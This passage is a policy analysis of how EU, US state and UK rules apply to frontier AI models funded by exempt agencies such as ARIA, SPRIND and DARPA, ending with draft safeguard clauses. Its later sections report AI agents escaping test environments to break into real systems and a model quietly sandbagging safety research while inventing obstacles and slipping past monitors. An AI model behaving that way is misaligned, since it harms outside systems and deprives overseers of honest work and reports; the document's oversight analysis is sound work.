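The Act exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes the exemption narrow. It would probably cover a model that a university built for its own experiments, but not one from a start-up that SPRIND wants to turn into a commercial rival to the American labs. Models that are built for scientists but that anyone can download are harder to classify, because other people may use them for something else.

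### Three American state laws

In the United States, the binding rules for developers come from the states. California's law, whose text is in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed a first version of its law in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

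All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the European threshold. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with many more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

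| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Exemption for academic research | No | Yes, for New York colleges | No |

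The reporting deadlines apply to every frontier developer, large or small, but the definition of a critical incident is narrow. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a library of open AI models, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). If an attack like this caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, it would count as a critical incident only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

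Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to test the model, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

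These laws would give the public little of the information that ARIA's FOI exemption lets it withhold. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and promise yearly summaries without company names. California's are due to begin in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

The laws would not apply to the funding agency either. New York and Illinois define a developer as a "person", a term they limit to nongovernmental organisations. California does not define "person", but the US Constitution generally prevents a state from regulating the federal government's own operations.

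New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not apply to accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research on AI, or to Empire AI, a state-backed computing partnership of universities. If DARPA paid a New York university to train a frontier model for research, the university would have no duties under the act. Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that California's law has no such exemption.

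### Rules for federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the federal AI rules that apply to the agencies themselves. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, whatever kind of agreement they sign. If an AI system could significantly affect the public, the agency must take minimum steps to manage the risk, and must stop using the system if it cannot reduce the risk properly. Agencies must publicly report and justify any waivers of these steps, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

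This is a real power to halt, but it applies to an agency's own use of AI, such as a tool that helps decide who receives a benefit. The guidance does not cover AI that agencies use to do basic or applied research, unless the research is meant to produce an application for an agency. Whether that exclusion applies to DARPA is debatable, because paying for research into new AI is not necessarily using AI to do research.

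OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) makes a similar exclusion for agencies' public inventories of their AI uses. It tells agencies to include a system when they are unsure, but lets them leave out research and national security systems.

The 2025 guidance's definition of an agency also matters for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme of AI for science. The definition includes the department but excludes government-owned laboratories run by contractors, as most of the department's national laboratories are. The guidance could still apply to AI that a laboratory develops on the department's behalf, subject to the exclusion for research. Because the contractors are nongovernmental, a state might try to treat one that trained a frontier model as a developer, though the contractor could argue that it was doing the federal government's work.

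OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) sets requirements for AI systems and services that agencies acquire. It exempts the intelligence agencies and, as Hunton notes, AI that an agency buys as part of a national security system.

### The 2026 executive order and Congress

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on frontier models. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

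Officials also had to design a voluntary scheme with developers. A company can ask whether its model qualifies and can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval, so no company has to take the tests, even if it receives public money. The threshold depends on hacking ability, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model qualify.

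Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. An earlier order told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. As of June 2026, there was no sign that the administration had sued a state, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*.

That month a Democrat and a Republican in the House released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. AP reported that leading Democrats and Republicans heavily criticised the draft. In September 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI immediately and preserve the states' ability to oversee the industry.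 Members later proposed stronger bills, some of which would let the government block dangerous models, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

The state laws let a state designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, which developers can then follow instead. Illinois will accept one only if it also requires independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Trump's June order would not qualify in any of the three states because it does not require companies to report incidents.

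### The testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute has no statute of its own, and it cannot demand a model, inspect a developer or stop a release. The government set it up in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, within DSIT, which already sponsored ARIA. The government is now abolishing DSIT, but moving the institute to another department would not by itself give it these powers.

Companies give the institute access by voluntary agreement. In late 2024, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI let it test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. It ran those tests with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The American body also relies on voluntary agreements. Both institutes can influence a company that wants their help or approval, but a company that expects bad results can refuse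 them access.

The British institute is subject to FOI law because it is part of a government department. If it tested a model that ARIA had funded, anyone could use that law to request records of the test from the institute, but not from ARIA. Officials could still withhold confidential or security-sensitive material.

Britain also has no equivalent of the EU or US state laws on frontier models. General laws on data protection and computer misuse apply to AI developers, but none of them requires a developer to check whether a model has dangerous abilities. An ARIA-funded team that trained a frontier model in Britain would face such a duty only under foreign law, for example if it released the model in the EU.

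### A small publicly funded developer

Legislators use computing power as a stand-in for danger because it is easy to measure and the most capable models have usually cost the most to train. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, training a model would cost about $14 million at the European threshold of 10^25 operations and about $140 million at the American threshold of 10^26. A team in the first stage of SPRIND's competition gets at most €3 million, which would not pay for either. A team that won all three stages would receive up to €26.5 million and could cross the European threshold by spending about half of it on one model.

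The threshold is an especially poor guide to SPRIND's competition because the agency chose teams that promised large gains in efficiency. A team that needed a tenth of the usual computing power could use 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26. It would then be at the threshold for the European safety duties and far below the one for the American duties.

Developers can also keep a model's computing total low through distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one. The original version of New York's law covered some distilled models, but the final version left them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

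California's legislature acknowledged this gap in its law, writing that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The European Commission can act faster by classifying a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities or reach justify it.

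SPRIND hopes each winner will raise about €1 billion, which could pay for a model trained with well over 10^26 operations before the company had many customers. Under the revenue test, such a company would be a frontier developer but not a large one. If California's law applied to it, it would have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each model it released, such as its intended uses and supported languages. It would not need a safety framework or have to publish any risk assessment.

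The California law also fines only large developers, so a smaller company would face no fine under it for failing to report an incident. Smaller companies still may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers, and in California those employees can sue. The EU's systemic-risk duties have no revenue test, so the same start-up would have to test its model and report serious incidents once it released the model there.

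### A model that stays in the laboratory

European law is much weaker before release. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that the AI Act does not apply to research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market. This exclusion does not cover testing a system in real-world conditions. But a publicly funded team could train a very capable model and study it for years with no duty under the Act to evaluate it for danger. SPRIND's teams are in this position now, and so is any European team that DARPA or ARIA pays for research alone.

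It is less clear whether the Act applies when a developer uses an unreleased model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments. Some researchers argue that this can count as putting an AI system into service, which would bring it under the Act unless the sole purpose is scientific research. The Act's preamble partly supports the opposite view. Under the preamble, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

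California covers unreleased models better, at least for large developers. Their frameworks must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York and Illinois have similar rules, although Illinois does not require the frameworks until 2028. Critical incidents count even if the company never released the model.

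A developer has to tell the public much less about a model it keeps in-house. The states require a transparency report only when a company "deploys" a model by making it available to others, and sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company could therefore give DARPA a model to test without publishing anything about it. If the armed forces then began using the model for their own work, the company would normally have to publish a report, though it could redact details to protect national security.

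### A defence project

Defence work is exempt from more of these rules than any other kind. The AI Act's *Article 2*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems released or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company does the work. *Recital 24*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the official reasons, including that the EU treaty keeps national security a matter for member states and that international law has a role in regulating military action.

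The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A company that sells the same system to an army and to hospitals must follow the Act for the hospitals' use. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes much ordinary police work. A government could try to avoid the Act by describing a police tool as a national security tool, and courts have not settled how far that would work.

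The exclusion also refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models, so a developer that releases a model to the public keeps its duties for that model even if a defence ministry is a customer. If a company built a model for a ministry alone, the ministry could argue that the Act does not apply, because another sentence in the same article preserves member states' powers over national security.

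In the United States, the three state laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators added this exception by amendment. A company would not have to assess the risk that a lawful military operation might use its model to cause mass casualties, but it would still have to consider whether the model might escape control or help a terrorist.

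California's law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal body and a frontier developer. New York and Illinois have no equivalent clause. If a defence agreement forbade a company to tell anyone outside the federal government about an accident, the company could argue that it no longer had to report the accident to California. This is the only case in which an agency's freedom to negotiate terms could remove a developer's safety duty.

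The law does not define "contract". Other transaction agreements are not procurement contracts under federal law, but they are binding, so a court would probably accept them as contracts. A company that worked through a consortium manager might have a weaker case, since its agreement would be with a private firm. Using a consortium manager delayed public access to Operation Warp Speed's vaccine agreements, but under California's clause it could leave the company with its full duty to report.

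OMB's 2025 guidance does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. It instead refers agencies to Defense Department policies, including the directive on autonomous weapons. That directive covers weapons systems, so it would not require testing of a general-purpose model that analysts use to summarise intelligence or write software.

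## What safety scrutiny would be lost in practice?

An exempt agency's AI project would lose few formal safety checks, because Britain and the United States have few. The larger loss would be that fewer outsiders could notice a danger and raise the alarm. The size of this loss depends on the agency and the stage of the project, which is easiest to see by following one imaginary project through all three stages.

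### One project, three funders

Suppose a start-up with little revenue gets £100 million from ARIA, €100 million from SPRIND or $100 million from DARPA to train a general-purpose model and sell it worldwide. At $2 an hour per chip, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. The pound and euro budgets would buy somewhat more, but salaries and failed runs would use up part of any budget. The model would therefore exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations but stay below the 10^26 at which the American state laws apply.

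ARIA spent £128.5 million on research and development in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). This project would equal more than three-quarters of that amount, about a quarter of what SPRIND invested in 2025, and just over 2% of DARPA's budget. ARIA's board could hardly overlook a project of that size, but it would be one of many large projects at DARPA.

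The table assumes that ARIA gives a grant, SPRIND funds the company directly and DARPA signs a prototype agreement. None of the three has funded a project like this, so the entries are inferences from the rules.

| | ARIA | SPRIND | DARPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At award: who must be told? | The public, afterwards, unless national security prevents it | The supervisory board, beforehand | Nobody outside the Defense Department beforehand; a federal database afterwards |
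| Who may look? | The sponsoring department and the National Audit Office | The board, the research ministry and the federal audit office | Congress, the inspector general and GAO, though GAO probably could not see the start-up's own records |
| Who can stop it? | ARIA, or a minister on national security grounds | SPRIND, its board, or the government as owner | DARPA's leaders, or Congress through the budget |
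| Before training: who must be told? | The European Commission, probably | The European Commission, probably | The European Commission, probably |
| Who may look? | Same as at award | Same as at award | Same as at award |
| Who can stop it? | ARIA, by withholding money | SPRIND, by withholding money | DARPA, by withholding money |
| After a dangerous incident in testing: who must be told? | ARIA, if the grant terms say so | SPRIND, if its terms say so; SPRIND must then probably tell the ministry | DARPA, if the agreement says so |
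| Who may look? | The sponsoring department, through ARIA | The ministry, through SPRIND | Congress and the inspector general, through DARPA |
| Who can stop it? | ARIA can stop paying, and a minister can order it to on security grounds | SPRIND can stop paying, and the government as owner can order it to | DARPA can stop paying |
| At release: who must be told? | Business customers and, in outline, the public, under EU law | The same | The same |
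| Who may look? | The EU's AI Office | The EU's AI Office | The EU's AI Office |
| Who can stop it? | The European Commission, in the EU only | The European Commission, in the EU only | The European Commission, in the EU only |

### At the award

Under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), ARIA, rather than ministers, decides which programmes to fund. ARIA normally needs approval for novel or contentious spending, but the agreement exempts its research from this rule. ARIA would therefore not need a minister's consent to fund an AI model just because it was controversial, but it would need consent to spend beyond its delegated limits. The agreement was due for review by January 2026, so some details may have changed.

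Outsiders would soon learn the start-up's name, because ARIA has to publish who receives its programme money. ARIA (2026) also lists contracts and grants above £25,000. Before the award, ARIA would have to consider national security and check whether the company might pass sensitive technology to a hostile state. Those checks concern who might get hold of the model, and the agreement does not require an assessment of what the model could do.

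SPRIND's managers would face the toughest questions. A project of this size needs the supervisory board's approval, so ministry officials and members of the Bundestag would see the proposal before SPRIND paid out any money, and together they could block it. They could ask about the project's dangers, although none of SPRIND's selection criteria would require them to.

At exactly $100 million, the DARPA project would be just below the threshold for requiring the director's written justification and far below the threshold for giving Congress advance notice. GAO probably could not examine the start-up's records either, because its usual audit right does not cover most companies that are new to government work.

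### Before training

No law in Britain, Germany or the United States requires a training run to be approved. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing-power threshold. Since the start-up plans to sell in the EU, it would probably have to give this notice before training began, whoever funded it. The notice is about computing power, and the start-up would not have to show anyone a safety plan.

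The funder has the most influence before the company spends the money, but knows the least at that stage because there is no model to test yet. The UK Parliament gave ARIA explicit power to attach conditions to its funding, including repayment and a duty to supply information, so ARIA could insist on tests and prompt reports of accidents. SPRIND and DARPA could negotiate similar terms, though few people outside the negotiations would know whether they had.

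### After a dangerous incident

Suppose that during a hacking test the model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's computers, but nobody is hurt. The start-up would probably have no duty under AI law to tell any public authority, because the EU's reporting duty begins at release and the American state laws do not cover a model this small. General law might still expose the incident. In Europe, for example, if the model had reached personal data, the hacked company might have to tell a data protection regulator, provided it noticed the break-in.

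The terms of the award would determine whether the funder heard about a dangerous result. ARIA must report unusual or major fraud to its department as soon as possible and lawsuits in a timely manner, but it has no specific duty to report a dangerous research result. ARIA says it responded to 96% of quarterly reports within 30 working days, which is reasonable for managing research but far too slow for responding to an accident.

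SPRIND has the clearest reporting duty of the three agencies. It must tell the research ministry at once about "difficulties" connected with its funding work, and a break-in would probably count. But this duty does not apply to the start-up, so the ministry would hear about a break-in only if the start-up had told SPRIND first.

None of the agencies could switch the model off. Each could stop paying the start-up, but computing costs come early, so most of the money might be spent by the time of the test. Three companies that lost SPRIND's funding after missing milestones carried on without it. A British minister could order ARIA to end its support on national security grounds, which could plausibly cover a model that breaks into computer systems, but the order would bind ARIA and the start-up would still have the model.

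With twice the money, the start-up could pass 10^26 operations. The American state laws would then generally require it to report the break-in, if the break-in met their narrow definition of a critical incident.

### At release

By the time the model was released, it would make almost no difference who had funded it. To sell in the EU, the start-up would have to test the model for systemic risks, and the Commission could order it to withdraw the model from that market. No British or American authority could block the release. A model built only for the Defense Department is the exception, because it would have no public release and might fall outside the AI Act.

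### How a danger could go unnoticed

An ordinary research council could not halt a dangerous model either, but more people could ask it difficult questions, and each exemption reduces their number.

The biggest loss would probably be public access to contract terms, because these determine who tests the model and who is told about an accident. People can request documents from ARIA's sponsoring department under FOI law. But under the framework agreement, ARIA is not expected to give the department information to answer these requests. ARIA's monthly reports to the department mainly cover cash and spending, so the department would probably hold little information on safety.

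Environmental information law would probably let a requester find out how much electricity the training had used, but not whether the model had helped a tester design a weapon. Even the electricity figure might take months. A legal commentator in Prospect thought that public bodies usually start by denying that the law applies at all.

Outsiders sometimes improve contract terms they can read, as critics did with OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. The critics had that chance only because a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had drawn attention to such terms.

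ARIA's programme directors and DARPA's managers can also pick a project without a panel of outside scientists. SPRIND does use outside experts, but each must pass a conflict check and sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the documents, according to the Bundesregierung. An expert who thought a project was reckless could normally tell SPRIND but not a journalist. Reviewers for ordinary funders also work in confidence and mostly judge scientific merit, so the loss is limited to one independent opinion at the stage when changing course is easiest.

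Intermediaries make it hard to tell who did the work. If DARPA's money went through a consortium manager, the federal database might name only the manager, as GAO found with the pandemic awards. An AI start-up might also rent computing power from one company, buy data from another and pay a third to test the model, and outsiders might never learn who did the testing. ARIA does better than DARPA on audit here because it must write the National Audit Office's right of access into its grants and contracts, including for subcontractors. But auditors would use that access to examine value for money, not the quality of the tests.

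Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because many of the people who understand frontier AI work for companies that build it. ARIA lost its chair when Matt Clifford moved to Anthropic, but the agency has other ties to the industry. Board member Max Jaderberg is chief AI officer at Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is an external adviser, and DeepMind is an unfunded partner. ARIA publishes these ties, and they are not evidence of bias.

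ARIA's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) applies to everyone who works with the agency and covers potential and non-financial interests, but it relies on judgement in each case. Ministers could set firmer procedures for board members by regulation. On a £100 million model project, an adviser from a rival company might want to block the work or learn from it, and one from a partner company might be slow to see its dangers. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave ARIA with fewer people able to recognise a problem.

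Finally, an exemption from procurement rules removes a check by losing bidders, who have technical knowledge, a financial motive and, under ordinary rules, a right to challenge the decision. Mills & Reeve, a British law firm, noted in 2022 that ARIA's exemption came amid wider concern about covid-19 contracts. The loss matters mainly for contracts, since procurement rules seldom apply to research grants. A losing bidder would also be complaining about lost business, and could raise safety only if the agency had made it a condition, for example if the winner had skipped a test that the call for proposals required.

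### What two disclosures revealed in 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

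A test score would have hidden all of this, because a model that breaks into its target does well on a hacking test. Only the full account showed that the target was real and that the model had ignored signs of this. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in a similar accident in July, and CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported another. Together, the disclosures pointed to a weakness in how the industry runs these tests, which no single company's account could have established.

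Anthropic chose to publish its account. American state law would probably not have required it to, since even the incidents that companies must report stay confidential. A start-up funded by ARIA might need the agency's permission to do the same if the confidentiality clauses in its grant agreement, which cover whatever the parties develop during the work, extended to test results.

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

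The model's poorer work was associated with its ethical doubts. OpenAI thought the model would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

This is awkward for ARIA, whose Safeguarded AI programme pays for safety research done by AI agents. If the agents quietly did poor work, ARIA would see a failed project, and it expects most of its projects to fail. Machine-checked proofs would stop an agent from passing off a false proof as a true one, but they would not show that it had given up too early or chosen a specification that was easy to meet. An outsider who had read OpenAI's report might ask ARIA which model a failed project had used, but FOI law would not oblige ARIA to answer.

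Both disclosures came from companies that looked for faults in their own models and published what they found. They provide little evidence of how often such faults occur at companies that look less hard or don't publish what they find.

### Why vaccines were different

Operation Warp Speed relaxed contracting rules, but the FDA still decided whether the vaccines could be given to the public. Critics of exemptions can argue that frontier AI has no equivalent regulator, so the rules an exemption would relax make up a larger share of the existing protection.

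Britain and the United States do lack an AI regulator with powers like the FDA's. The FDA could keep a trial on hold, demand stronger evidence and refuse authorisation, but no official could do any of this with the start-up's model. The gap during testing may be more serious, because that is when the Claude models broke into real systems. A regulator that checked only finished models would have acted too late. Vaccine trials also had independent boards monitoring them while they were under way.

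The argument is weaker in Germany, where EU law gives officials real powers over a model once it reaches the market. Before release, though, SPRIND's start-up would face almost as little scrutiny as ARIA's.

It is harder to show that the waived rules would protect anyone from a dangerous model. Legislators did not design procurement and FOI laws to do that. Ordinary purchasing rules did not lead to tests of the government's disaster planning tool, and FOI law played only a supporting part in ending Total Information Awareness. These rules give outsiders a chance to notice a problem, which matters more when no official has the job of looking. The critics are therefore right to a modest extent. Waiving a rule probably reduces safety more for an AI model than for a vaccine, but keeping the rule would add only a little.

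Private companies do nearly all frontier training, so they are the other natural comparison. A start-up that raised the same £100 million from investors would face the same AI laws, but its funder would not answer to the National Audit Office, a sponsoring department or a parliamentary committee. Money from an exempt agency therefore brings less scrutiny than ordinary public money but more than private money. If the realistic alternative is a private investor, the exemptions look much less harmful to oversight.

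### Would FOI law hide everything anyway?

Recent events in Washington support the view that safety scrutiny would be lost. Protect Democracy Project, an American nonprofit, requested the text of the government's voluntary scheme for testing frontier models before release, and then sued. The administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October, officials said that all 30 records they had found were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

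FOI law is also slow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall writes that the American backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025 and that the Department of Education took 171 days on average to process a simple request. A company could train, test and release a model in that time.

But officials in Washington still had to list what they were withholding, so the public knows there is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. The nonprofit can also ask the court to review their reasons for withholding it. ARIA would not have to supply a list, and nobody could challenge its reasons under the FOI Act.

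In Britain, the FOI exemption for commercial interests does not apply when the public interest in disclosure is strong enough, according to Statewatch. During the debate on the ARIA Bill, the Information Commissioner's Office argued that the law's safeguards "allow a balance to be struck", the News Media Association reported. An accident with a dangerous model would be a strong case for disclosure, but because ARIA is exempt from FOI, nobody has to weigh the public interest in disclosing it.

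### Does secrecy protect the model?

Secrecy is easiest to justify for a model's weights, its learned numbers, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls. But ordinary FOI exemptions for trade secrets and security would almost certainly cover weights, so protecting them does not require exempting an agency from FOI law entirely. Outsiders also do not need the weights to judge an incident. Anthropic, for example, described its four break-ins without releasing any model.

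Detailed test results are harder to handle because a precise account of how a model broke into a system could help an attacker. This is a good reason to redact a document or delay its release, and ARIA has already redacted technical details under environmental information law.

### Could flexible agreements demand more safety?

For a model below the legal thresholds, an agreement may be the only source of binding safety duties before release. GAO says other transaction agreements let both sides start with a "blank sheet of paper". An official could use one to include tests before and after training, an independent evaluator, immediate notice of accidents and a right to halt the work. A standard contract would not necessarily include any of these.

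There is little public evidence that agencies use their freedom to negotiate stricter safety terms. SPRIND's published criteria for its frontier AI competition include no safety tests. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department used its bargaining power to press for fewer limits on how it could use the company's models. Officials who need quick results have little reason to bargain for a test that might stop their own project. If the terms stay secret, outsiders can't check how strict an agreement is.

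### Does funding safety research make up for it?

ARIA is spending more than £100 million on Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust, and in July 2025 it signed a collaboration agreement with the AI Security Institute. ARIA's staff might recognise a dangerous result sooner than officials in an ordinary ministry would. But research that makes AI safer in general does not check a particular model, and ARIA would be judging a project it had chosen and paid for. The institute would be more independent, but it cannot demand access to a model. It would need the start-up's consent or a grant condition that ARIA had chosen to include.

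## Which safeguards are compatible with speed?

ARIA could include a right of access for the AI Security Institute in every AI grant without a change in the law, and SPRIND and DARPA could write similar terms. Negotiating these terms would take an agency some time. Stronger safeguards, such as an outside board that can halt a project, would take longer and usually need legislation.

Nobody has measured how much any of these safeguards would delay an AI project, so the delays below are estimates based on how each safeguard works.

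| Safeguard | What it would reveal | Likely delay | New law needed? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of awards and key terms | Who gets the money, who tests the model and who hears about accidents | None before the award | Only to make it a legal duty | The US health department's online library of vaccine agreements |
| Testing, incident and audit clauses | Test results and accidents, mainly to the funder | Days to negotiate, and up to three weeks per test | No | Federal terms for buying AI |
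| Funding released after safety tests | Whether a team has tested its model before it gets more money | Small, if other work continues | No | SPRIND's stages and DARPA's milestones |
| Outside safety board with power to halt | An independent view on whether to continue | Days to months | Yes, unless each team agrees by contract | Monitoring boards in vaccine trials |
| Security-cleared committee | Secret projects, to a few people | Small | Probably in Britain, less so in the United States | Intelligence committees |
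| Whistleblower protection | Dangers that managers missed or hid | None | Partly | US protection for contractors' staff |
| Exemptions that expire | Whether the exemption has worked | None for most projects | Yes | DARPA's trial authority of 1989 |

### A public register

A register entry could fit on one page. It would list the recipient and its parent company, the amount, the type of agreement, who will test the model, how quickly the team must report accidents, and who can stop the work. If the agency published the entry a month after signing, the register would not delay the award.

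ARIA already lists its larger contracts and grants, so it would only need to add the terms. SPRIND has two frontier AI teams whose names it has not released. It could publish their terms immediately and their names later. Neither government would need new legislation. British ministers could ask for a register through ARIA's framework agreement. The SPRIND Freedom Act leaves the details of SPRIND's work to a contract with two ministries, and the ministries could renegotiate it.

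Somebody has to check the register's entries. In the United States, officials still sometimes name only the consortium manager in the federal procurement database, even after a fix that GAO recommended. A register would also show only that a team had agreed to a test, so the public would need a summary of the results as well.

### Who wants conditions on public AI money

The most direct proposal comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president, Brad Carson, wrote to President Trump in May 2026 after Anthropic's Claude Mythos raised fears about AI-assisted hacking. The group's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposed giving federal contracts only to developers whose models had completed a government evaluation and received approval for release. The evaluation would cover weapons as well as hacking. Carson also wanted companies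 to report incidents and near misses whether or not they had released the model, and wanted GAO to be able to audit the scheme.

The proposal would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the past year or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. It would therefore not cover most of the teams that ARIA and SPRIND fund. It targets companies that sell to the government, which have more to lose from exclusion than a start-up seeking one grant.

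The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, also wants tougher conditions, but on jobs, energy bills and pollution. None would require a safety test of a model. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes that companies receiving federal support for data centres disclose their owners, energy use and water use in a public database. Companies that broke the conditions would automatically have to repay some of the money, and their own statements would not count as proof of compliance. The institute would prefer to end most of the subsidies.

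In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models before release, whether or not they receive public money. This would reach the private companies that do nearly all frontier training, but Congress would have to pass a law, whereas an agency can add a clause to its next agreement.

The US government has already adopted one set of AI contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, circulated drafts in March and June 2026, and its final clause took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). The clause covers contracts in which a large language model processes government data. It mainly protects that data, but parts of it would also work for safety.

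Under GSA's June draft clause, a contractor had 72 hours to report that a supplier was breaking the terms, and seven days to report a change that weakened a model's safeguards. The government could run its own automated tests without revealing the questions, and companies did not have to hand over model weights, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The clause is part of the ordinary purchasing rules, so it does not automatically apply to other transaction agreements, and it does not apply to ARIA or SPRIND.

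### A testing clause

For an agency that funds a team to train a general-purpose model, a testing clause might read:

> The agency will choose and pay an independent evaluator to test each model named in this agreement. The tests will cover help with cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and attempts to escape human control. The evaluator will test the model when training ends and again before anyone outside the team can use it. Until the first report arrives, the team will keep the model off the internet and away from its other systems. Before any hacking test, the evaluator will confirm that the model cannot reach real outside systems. The team will give the evaluator enough access to run these tests, including a version without safety filters, but need not hand over the model's weights. The evaluator will report to the agency and the team within 15 working days. The agency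 will make the next payment once the team has completed the tests and dealt with any serious danger they reveal, and will not withhold money for a poor score alone.

The check before hacking tests addresses the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's four break-ins. The clause's last sentence matters because a team that loses money over a bad score has a reason to make its model look weaker than it is.

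A late report would keep the model isolated, but the team could continue its other work. The alternative is to treat silence as consent, as German law does when the finance ministry takes too long to decide on a SPRIND investment. That would be faster, but an overloaded evaluator might let a dangerous model through by missing a deadline.

### An incident clause

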